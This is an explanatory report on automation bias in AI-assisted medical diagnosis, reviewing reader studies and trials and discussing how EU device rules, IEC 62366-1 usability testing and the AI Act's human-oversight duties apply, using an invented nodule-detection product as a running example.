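With the software, about 15 times as many answers changed from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong, and accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points. In only 12 of the 32 correct-to-wrong changes did a pathologist adopt a wrong prediction from the software. The other 20 are more likely to be ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same slide twice don't always give the same answer. A raw count of correct-to-wrong changes can therefore overstate automation bias.

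There were only 12 new errors in 5,264 readings, mainly because the model was wrong in only 120 of them. The pathologists' final answer matched the model's wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 readings. In 81 of the 93, they had already been wrong without the software, so the wrong prediction added no new error, although a correct one might have helped. At most 39 of the 120 answers had been right without the software, and 12 of these became wrong. Pathologists who had been right therefore switched to the model's wrong answer at least three times in ten.

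### Planted errors in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

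| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

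The gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The two effects cannot be separated because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without the system. For example, if very experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time unaided, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 25.

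The system was also simulated. Sánchez notes that it made errors far more often than software in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate could have affected the result in either direction. Radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions may have become warier, whereas they might trust a product that is almost always right more and find its rare errors harder to spot. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

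### Real false alarms from a commercial product

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by testing mdbrain, a product already in use that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst) on MRI scans of the blood vessels. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, took 20 examinations from a practice that routinely used mdbrain. Ten contained at least one false alarm, and the other ten contained only correct marks. Two senior neuroradiologists set the reference standard by consensus and found 12 aneurysms.

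Three of the nine readers were inexperienced (trainees with at most a year of neuroradiology), three were moderately experienced (qualified radiologists), and three were very experienced (qualified neuroradiologists). Each read all 20 examinations with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, using it for half of them in each session. They did not know the purpose of the study or how many false alarms it contained. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the software was right. When using the software, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

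The readers rated each section of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The last column of the table shows how often they gave a rating of 1 to places the software had wrongly marked.

| Readers | Sensitivity, without → with | Specificity, without → with | False alarms rated "certainly absent", without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 | 19 → 7 of 30 |
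| Moderately experienced | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 18 → 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 19 → 19 of 30 |
| All nine | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 56 → 40 of 90 |

With the software, readers overall found more aneurysms, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds (bottom row). Their average specificity did not change, but it fell by 15 points among inexperienced readers and rose by 6 to 9 points in the other groups. None of these changes in specificity was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with three readers per group.

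The ratings of the false alarms are clearer evidence. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The shift in their ratings was statistically significant. Moving from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" is not a wrong diagnosis, but it affected what they recommended. They advised a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms with the software, compared with 9 without it. They recommended catheter angiography, a more invasive test, once in each condition.

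Almost all the improvement in sensitivity also came from the same trainees. A manufacturer that reported only the average could truthfully claim better detection at the same specificity, but this would mislead a hospital where trainees read the scans. All nine readers saw the same marks, so testing the algorithm alone could not have revealed the difference between the trainees and the other readers.

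The study was small, and half its cases contained false alarms, so it does not show how often the bias would occur in routine practice. Some follow-up may also have been unrelated to bias, since two radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up the software's findings even if they doubted them. The study also did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. This is a serious gap, because many readers assumed the product was designed for high sensitivity and were not very worried about misses.

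### Cancers the software did not flag

An eye-tracking study tested omission errors in breast screening directly. The study came from Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham (AuntMinnieEurope, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). Ten screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The set included 14 examinations on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

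For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a possible explanation from eye tracking, which showed that readers using the AI were less likely to look at these cancers and spent less time on them. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the area was normal.

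Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the study was small and used a set with far more AI errors than usual. The study still estimates $b$ for the same cancers with and without software. Readers found most of the missed cancers when working alone, so these cancers were not simply too hard for people to see.

### Radiographers and pathologists

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a poor algorithm in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. It had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 arm and hand examinations in the experiment. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each received three examinations. They first answered unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the algorithm, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

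Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points between the first and last answers when the algorithm was right, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Students were also more likely to say that the algorithm's diagnosis had changed their mind. Average accuracy over all cases still rose from about 52% to 61%, so an algorithm that was wrong in more than 40% of cases could have passed a test based only on whether users improved on average. Participants' starting accuracy was unusually low, perhaps partly because many viewed the images on phones or home computers, so the size of the gain does not show how much accuracy would improve in hospitals.

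*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which eight pathologists read 115 slides of throat tissue, ranging from normal to invasive cancer, with and without an algorithm. Sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% without the algorithm to 89% with it. The group missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings with the algorithm, compared with about 54 without it.

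In 19 of the 35 misses, the algorithm had also missed the cancer. These 19 readings came from only six slides, and in five of them the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone. Less experienced pathologists tended to make the worse errors. Two of them accepted predictions of normal tissue or a mild abnormality, while two head and neck specialists who also missed cancers chose a high-grade abnormality, the category closest to cancer. In another 15 misses, the algorithm had correctly identified cancer and the pathologists overruled it. In this experiment, pathologists missed more cancers by ignoring correct advice than by switching from a correct answer.

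Experience does not always make such a difference, and small studies can exaggerate its effect. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that clinicians still in training were never correct when autism software gave the wrong suggestion, while fully trained clinicians were correct two-thirds of the time. But each of the 21 clinicians judged only two cases with the software, so a few different answers could change these figures substantially.

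### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give a conclusion and an argument for it. Checking a written diagnosis may take as much work as making one, whereas a radiologist can check an area circled on an image by looking at it. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, carried out in Pakistan in 2025, tested how physicians respond when a language model's advice is wrong.

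According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model. One group received the model's normal suggestions. The other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate. Because consultation was optional, the result suggests that being free to ignore a model does not protect physicians enough from its errors.

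Evidence from real consultations is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who hadn't. It found no systematic difference in history-taking, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that physicians were not simply copying the model. However, the analysis did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it could have missed physicians being misled by an occasional bad suggestion.

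Wrong human advice can mislead clinicians too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced physicians' accuracy under either label. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the risk is not unique to software, but the risk still needs measuring for each product because one product may give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals.

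### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to hide output that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong ones and displayed a message leaving the decision to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would have hidden its prediction.

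| | Clinicians alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding wrong predictions removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. This resembles the omission errors in mammography. The test also gave this approach an advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. In an exploratory analysis, undertreatment barely rose among clinicians who had used such tools before, so familiarity may help.

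A softer version is to show the prediction with a confidence score. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues did so, and all six slides on which both the algorithm and pathologists missed cancer carried a low score. The less experienced pathologists followed the predictions anyway. The scores may have prevented other errors, but the study could not show this because it had no group without scores. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests a stronger version for language models, in which physicians see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

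Explanations can reduce accuracy. In the radiography experiment, heatmaps lowered accuracy on examinations that showed an injury or disease from about 66% to 58%, before the algorithm's diagnosis raised it to 72%. The evidence on training is inconclusive. The physicians in Pakistan were misled despite their course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so they might have done even worse without it.

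Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the software's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports this recommendation from researchers who had altered 30% of an AI's advice on mammograms. The radiography experiment suggests that this is not enough, since participants first answered unaided and still became less accurate when the algorithm was wrong. Second reading in which radiologists may only add findings would prevent them from dropping what they found alone. But they could still make commission errors by adding the software's false findings, and they might be less careful the first time if they expect a second chance.

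Manufacturers could also lower the threshold to reduce misses, but the mdbrain experiment shows that inexperienced readers may act on the extra false alarms. A manufacturer that adopts any of these remedies should therefore test it with the intended users and report false positives and false negatives separately.

### When an average gain is enough

A manufacturer can reply that software should be judged by its net benefit. Clinicians make mistakes without software too, and rejecting a product because it causes some new errors could leave patients with more errors overall. Guo and colleagues' results support this view, since all eight pathologists became more accurate and far more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also found that pathologists missed fewer cancers overall, even though over-reliance caused some new misses.

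The reply is sound as long as trusting the software has the same balance of benefit and harm in practice as in the study. That balance depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, so the same habit of trust could be beneficial overall in one hospital and harmful in another. Suppose the software detects 90% of cancers and, as in the eye-tracking study, readers find 39% of those it misses instead of 71%. The team's sensitivity would fall by 3.2 percentage points. Readers could make up for this by finding 3.6 percentage points more of the cancers the software flags, which seems achievable. If the software detected only 70% of cancers at another hospital, the loss would be 9.6 points, and readers would need to find almost 14 points more of the flagged cancers.

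The balance also depends on the consequences of each type of error. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm and cite typical software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, this software would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162. If inexperienced readers reacted as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms with the software and recommend about 65 more follow-up MRI scans for false alarms. This is only a rough projection from three readers. A gain in average accuracy can't show whether the extra detections justify the extra scans, which requires a clinical judgement about the value of finding an aneurysm and the burden of unnecessary scans.

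An average can also hide a group that the product harms. In the radiography experiment, students became more accurate overall but slightly less accurate on examinations that showed an injury or disease. If the intended purpose includes students or trainees, better results for their senior colleagues don't offset this decline. Studies may also miss harm because, as Sánchez notes, researchers usually size trials to detect a benefit and seldom make them large enough to detect harm.

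The MDR requires manufacturers to minimise foreseeable risks even when a device has a reliable net benefit, and these experiments make it hard to argue that automation bias is unforeseeable. Even if NoduleMark's manufacturer showed that radiologists find more cancers with it, the manufacturer would still need to find out how radiologists respond to false circles and unmarked cancers, and whether changing the display or the reading order would mislead fewer of them.

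## Usability testing and the duty of human oversight

Usability engineering, the practice of designing and testing a device around the people who will operate it, is an established way for manufacturers to find out whether a display misleads its users. The international standard for medical devices is IEC 62366-1, whose current edition dates from 2015 and was amended in 2020. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error but does not define the term or prescribe a method. Most manufacturers therefore take the definition and method from the standard, although it is voluntary.

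A manufacturer that follows a standard can presume that it meets the matching MDR requirements only if the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, is listed. IEC 62366-1 was not listed in early 2025, although the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to prepare a version for listing. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that the Commission has continued to add standards, so a manufacturer should check the list before claiming the presumption. Even if unlisted, IEC 62366-1 still counts as evidence of good practice, and notified bodies generally expect manufacturers to follow it.

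### From the use specification to the final test

The process starts with a use specification, which sets out the patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works. For NoduleMark, the users are radiologists who read screening CT scans at a workstation, often with interruptions. Radiographers would be a separate user group.

The manufacturer then identifies features of the user interface that could affect safety, and the mistakes people might make with them. In NoduleMark, these features include the circles, the score beside each circle and the message that appears when the analysis fails. An unmarked scan could also affect safety, because a radiologist may take the lack of circles to mean that there are no nodules.

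The manufacturer then identifies hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of events during use that could lead to harm. In one scenario, a scan cuts off the top of the lungs and NoduleMark displays a warning that its analysis is incomplete. The radiologist overlooks the warning, assumes the software has checked everything and reports the scan as clear. The manufacturer can include all the scenarios in the final test or select those with the most severe potential harm.

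During design, the manufacturer runs formative evaluations to find weaknesses in the interface while it is still easy to change. These can be small and informal, and they have no pass mark. If two out of five radiologists think a NoduleMark score of 60 means a 60% chance of cancer, the designers can replace the number or explain it, then test again.

In the summative evaluation, which comes last, intended users work through the selected scenarios with the finished interface, and the manufacturer looks for objective evidence that they can use it safely. If someone makes a use error, the manufacturer must find the cause, then either improve the interface or explain why further improvement is unnecessary or impracticable and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

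That last judgement belongs to risk management under ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A common way to estimate the probability is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as a patient with cancer receiving a clear report, and $P_2$ is the probability that this situation leads to harm. Usability work identifies ways the situation can arise. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control measure is effective, whether it is a human check or an alarm.

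### Use error, correct use and abnormal use

IEC 62366-1 defines a use error as a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term doesn't imply blame, since use errors can come from a poor match between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings. The user may never notice them. A device malfunction that causes an unexpected result is not a use error under the standard.

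Normal use means operating the device according to its instructions, or according to accepted practice if it has none. Use errors can occur during normal use, and correct use is normal use without use errors.

Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission, such as sabotage, that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. Both conditions must hold, so a manufacturer can't dismiss a predictable shortcut as abnormal use just because the instructions forbid it.

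### When the radiologist correctly reads a wrong output

Suppose NoduleMark fails to circle a cancer. The radiologist sees no circles, trusts the software, looks through the images less carefully than usual and reports the scan as clear. The radiologist has read the display correctly, and the software has worked within its stated sensitivity of 90%.

There is a good case for calling this a use error. NoduleMark's manufacturer intends radiologists to examine the whole scan, including the areas the software has not circled. A radiologist who skims those areas has omitted an action, and the result is not what the manufacturer intended. The interface may also have contributed, since an empty overlay looks the same whether the lungs are healthy or the algorithm has missed something. In the mammography eye-tracking experiment, readers were less likely to look at cancers the AI had left unmarked,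 so the behaviour is foreseeable and a manufacturer can design against it.

The case against calling this a use error starts from the purpose of the standard, which is to make interfaces safe to use. This radiologist saw and understood the output, and the original mistake was the algorithm's. Radiologists also miss cancers when they read without software, and nobody calls those misses use errors. If every wrong diagnosis counted as a use error, the summative evaluation would become a test of diagnostic skill, and a well-designed interface could fail because the cancers in the test were faint.

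If the radiologist stopped searching because there were no circles, the omission fits the definition. If they examined the spot and mistook it for a blood vessel, the error is more naturally called a clinical misjudgement, although the missing circle may have influenced it. The final report looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the manufacturer needs to know where the radiologist looked and whether radiologists usually find the same cancer unaided.

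The label of abnormal use rarely applies, although it would suit a manufacturer best because it puts the problem outside the interface. Relaxed attention is not a deliberate violation. A radiologist who opens only the circled images to get through the list faster does act deliberately, but the manufacturer can still change the interface, for example by showing the circles only after an unaided reading.

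The manufacturer has to estimate and control the risk whether or not the event is a use error, because ISO 14971 also covers the risks of correct use. In the screening group of 10,000 people, NoduleMark misses five of the 50 cancers. If radiologists find 60% of those five, two people with cancer receive a clear report after both the software and the radiologist have missed it, so $P_1$ for this sequence of events is 2 in 10,000. If radiologists search less carefully and find only 20%, four people receive one, and $P_1$ is 4 in 10,000. If radiologists would have found 60% unaided, the software's presence accounts for the difference, which is 200 people in a programme that screens a million.

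If a clinician trusts a wrong output, labelling this a use error affects who deals with it. A use error goes into the usability file, becomes a hazard-related use scenario and may be tested in the summative evaluation. Without the label, the usability team could treat the miss as an accuracy problem, while the clinical team treats it as a human mistake and reports only the algorithm's sensitivity. The MDR also includes use errors "due to ergonomic features" in its definition of an incident, so the label could influence what a manufacturer investigates after the product goes on sale. The safest course is to enter the trusted wrong output in the risk file under its own name and link it to both the usability and the clinical evidence.

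### Why 15 users cannot replace a reader study

IEC 62366-1 doesn't set a number of participants for the summative evaluation. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group, and manufacturers that also sell in the US often use this number.

Suppose 15 radiologists each face one scenario and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{15}$. The upper confidence limit is the failure rate at which such a clean result would be just improbable enough to reject:

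$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a one-sided 95% limit or 0.025 for the upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval.

| Users, none of whom fails | Upper limit, one-sided | Upper limit, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Other methods give similar results for 15 users. A test in which no user fails is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of almost one radiologist in five. If the true rate were 10%, a test with 15 users would have about a 21% chance of showing no failures.

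In the earlier example, radiologists accept 95% of the correct circles and find 60% of the cancers the software misses, which gives a team sensitivity of 91.5%. If 18.1% of correct circles went unnoticed and the radiologists then missed those cancers, the team's sensitivity would fall to about 76%, below the 85% that the same radiologists reach without software. A summative evaluation with no failures could not rule out such a drop.

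A usability test measures whether people can operate the interface safely, and participants usually see only a handful of cases. There is normally no unaided arm, so the test can't show whether NoduleMark helps. Suppose the manufacturer included one missed cancer and nine of the 15 radiologists found it. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 32% to 84%, and it would apply only to that scan. If only five had found it, the interval would be 12% to 62%. The two intervals overlap so much that the test could barely distinguish a careful group from a complacent one. More users would narrow the intervals but would not change what the test measures. Notified bodies therefore have good reason to object when manufacturers offer usability data in place of clinical endpoints.

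A summative evaluation can reveal why people go wrong, whereas a reader study normally records only the diagnosis. A radiologist who mistakes NoduleMark's score for a probability of cancer but happens to recommend the right follow-up counts as a success in a reader study. In a usability test, an observer can discover the mistake by asking what the score means.

Reader studies also tend to remove the situations in which interfaces fail. The researchers prepare the scans in advance, leave out those the software couldn't process, and train the readers on the study platform. As a result, they may never learn that users overlook the warning about an incomplete scan, mistake "analysis still running" for "nothing found", or open the previous patient's results. Such failures may be too rare to change an average but can seriously harm a patient, so a manufacturer needs usability tests as well as reader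 studies.

### A test scenario with a missed nodule

NoduleMark's manufacturer could include a wrong output in the summative evaluation without turning it into a small reader study. The scenario below is invented.

Fifteen radiologists who read lung screening scans each read eight scans at a normal reading station, with the final version of NoduleMark and the usual instructions. The software's output is correct on the first six scans, so that the radiologists have some reason to trust it. The seventh is a real case that the software got wrong. It circles a harmless scar in the right lung and leaves a clearly visible 9 mm nodule in the left lung unmarked. In a pilot, 90% of radiologists found this nodule without software. The eighth scan is routine and is included so that the seventh doesn't stand out as the end of the test.

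The workstation records which images each radiologist opens. After the last scan, an observer asks each radiologist how they read the seventh scan and what they think it means when an area has no circle.

| What the radiologist does | How to classify it | What the manufacturer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the left lung and reports the nodule | Correct use | Records the success |
| Stops after assessing the circled scar | Use error | Considers a change to the display or reading order |
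| Believes that an area without circles is clear | Use error, even if they report the nodule | Changes the wording or how the software shows its limits |
| Examines the nodule and judges it harmless | Clinical misjudgement | Passes the case on to the reader study |

Some misses would be unsurprising, because 10% of radiologists missed the nodule unaided. At that rate, one or two of 15 people would miss it on average, and five or more would miss it only about 1% of the time. The manufacturer should still investigate every miss, because even one could reveal a flaw in the display.

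The scenario's main weakness is that people in a usability test expect traps. Six correct outputs also can't build the trust that users develop over months with an accurate product. The scenario could therefore miss complacency that develops later. It is better at detecting misunderstandings, such as the belief that NoduleMark clears the areas it does not mark.

### Oversight and declared accuracy in the AI Act

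The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes a separate duty of human oversight. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. In practice, this includes AI devices in MDR classes IIa, IIb and III. NoduleMark would be high-risk because software that informs diagnosis normally belongs in one of these classes.

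Article 14 requires providers, who for medical devices are the manufacturers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A deployer is an organisation or person, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system under its own authority.

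The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and interrupt the system. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that, like NoduleMark, give information or recommendations for human decisions.

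Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still miss a cancer the software did not mark. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even after a 20-hour course on AI. A manufacturer could put a paragraph about over-reliance in the instructions and argue that it had enabled awareness. The requirement that oversight be effective suggests a stronger standard, but Article 14 does not define effectiveness as a detection rate or any other number.

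Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires manufacturers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy that deployers can expect, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and the oversight measures. Both articles refer to the accuracy of the AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system, so they are most naturally read as requiring manufacturers to declare standalone performance.

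For NoduleMark, the instructions would therefore give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. They would not have to include the 84% sensitivity and 90% specificity that radiologists reach when using it. A hospital could easily take the declared 90% sensitivity as the share of cancers it will detect. Articles 13 and 15 do not prevent the manufacturer from publishing both pairs of figures, which would give the hospital a much better idea of what to expect.

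### Whether a manufacturer must measure oversight

MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers by member-state experts, explains how the two laws fit together. The MDCG (2025) endorsed it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board. Like the group's guidance on clinical evaluation, the document is not binding.

The answer to Question 17, on usability, says manufacturers must apply usability engineering, and it repeats the MDR's requirement on use error. According to the MDCG, all three regulations (the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act) require documentation of the process and its outcomes. The answer doesn't mention IEC 62366-1, sample sizes or accuracy.

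The answer to question 18 describes oversight mainly as a design matter. The manufacturer should let people intervene in critical decisions, and the system must not be able to override its own built-in constraints. The measures should suit the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. More supervision is not always safer. In question 19's example of a highly autonomous surgical device, human intervention at a critical moment could endanger the patient.

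Under Question 19, oversight can also be a risk management measure. Manufacturers should then follow the usual order of priority, with safe design first, protective measures such as alarms second and safety information last. A warning in NoduleMark's instructions about automation bias is safety information. Showing the circles only after an unaided reading would be a design measure and should rank higher.

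The answer to question 24 comes closest to requiring a measurement. It states that the AI Act adds a requirement to validate high-risk medical AI for human oversight, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Since oversight and accuracy are separate items, a manufacturer can't validate oversight by showing that the algorithm is accurate. But the answer doesn't specify validation methods, and it refers readers to MDCG 2020-1 for more on clinical evidence, which leaves the dispute over testing clinicians unresolved.

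One can argue for a stronger obligation from question 23. The AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand, partly to ensure compliance with the Act's requirements. Oversight is one of those requirements, so it arguably needs a metric too. For NoduleMark, this could be the share of wrong outputs that radiologists correct. But a manufacturer could answer that the metric only has to suit the product, and instead measure the share of users who can explain the software's limits or switch off the circles. Neither the Act nor the guidance clearly rules this out.

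The duty therefore requires manufacturers to validate oversight in some way, but it does not require a reader study. ISO 14971 can require more, depending on what the manufacturer claims. If NoduleMark's risk file only lists radiologist review as part of the workflow, a usability test may be enough to show that review is possible. If the file lowers the estimated risk because radiologists catch 60% of the cancers the software misses, the manufacturer needs evidence for that figure. That evidence could come from a reader study with enough cancers that the software missed, but not from a usability test in which 15 people complete one scenario each.

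### The delay to 2028 and the dispute over deployers

Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the extra time is meant to help businesses understand and apply standards and guidelines, many of which are still being developed.

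Products already on the market before that date must meet the new requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A 2027 version of NoduleMark could therefore stay on sale unchanged without meeting Article 14. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. This could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

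The requirements could also be reduced before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt acts specifying where it will limit certain duties, including those in Articles 9 to 15, because product law such as the MDR already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplicate work under the two sets of rules. The separate oversight duty in Article 14 could become narrower for medical devices if the Commission decided that the MDR's provisions on use error already achieve the same result.

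The MDR reform proposed in December 2025 would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) describes this as a light-touch regime under the AI Act, with the device regulations as the main framework. The European Parliament backed such a move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. However, the final omnibus moved only machinery, so medical devices remain in Section A for now. Parliament's health committee voted on the MDR reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association whose member groups run notified bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

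The German Medical Association (2026) objected more specifically in July that, if the proposal passed, hospitals would lose their duties as deployers under the AI Act and the MDR would not replace them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign people to oversee high-risk systems, control the input data where they are responsible for it, and monitor and report incidents. The MDR has no concept of a deployer. Its "user" is the professional or lay person who operates the device, and the MDCG also warns against treating the two terms as equivalent.

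The proposal could still bring manufacturers' duties back into the law, because the Commission would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it sets rules for AI devices. The German Medical Association considers this too weak and wants the Commission to include the requirements. Even the duty to take account would not cover Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act. The association therefore asks lawmakers either to drop the move or to write both sets of duties into the MDR, and to avoid any gap between the old and new rules. CPME (2026), which represents doctors across Europe, also wants the current arrangement to continue.

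The device industry disagrees. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, and the trade association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate this work without protecting patients any better. This argument is reasonable for assessing manufacturers, but it does not address what hospitals must do.

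Hospitals' duties affect how far the manufacturer's evidence applies. Suppose NoduleMark performs well in tests with trained radiologists who have time to read each scan in full. Article 26 would require a hospital to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Without Article 26, unless national law imposed a similar duty, a hospital could give the role to an inexperienced doctor with too little time, and the manufacturer's results would be little guide to the care that the hospital's patients receive.

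## Trials and routine use

Participants' decisions in reader studies and usability tests do not affect any patient's care. A prospective study follows patients from the examination onwards while clinicians use the software at work. Researchers randomly select which patients' examinations the software analyses in a randomised trial, whereas in an observational study they record the results after hospitals or clinicians make that choice.

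Trials and routine use both reflect the real prevalence of disease, and the decisions affect patients. In breast screening, radiologists find roughly one cancer in every 150 to 200 women. The software also has to work with each hospital's image viewer, worklist and meetings. Researchers can measure how many readings it saves, how many biopsies follow and how many interval cancers appear after a clear result. Doctors can also investigate findings that only the software flagged, which they can't do with stored cases.

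### How older mammography software fared

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, early studies measured how often CAD marked cancers on selected mammograms. CAD did well in these studies, and some reader studies were also promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women with interval cancers. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

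Seven US facilities began using computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means more false alarms, and their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

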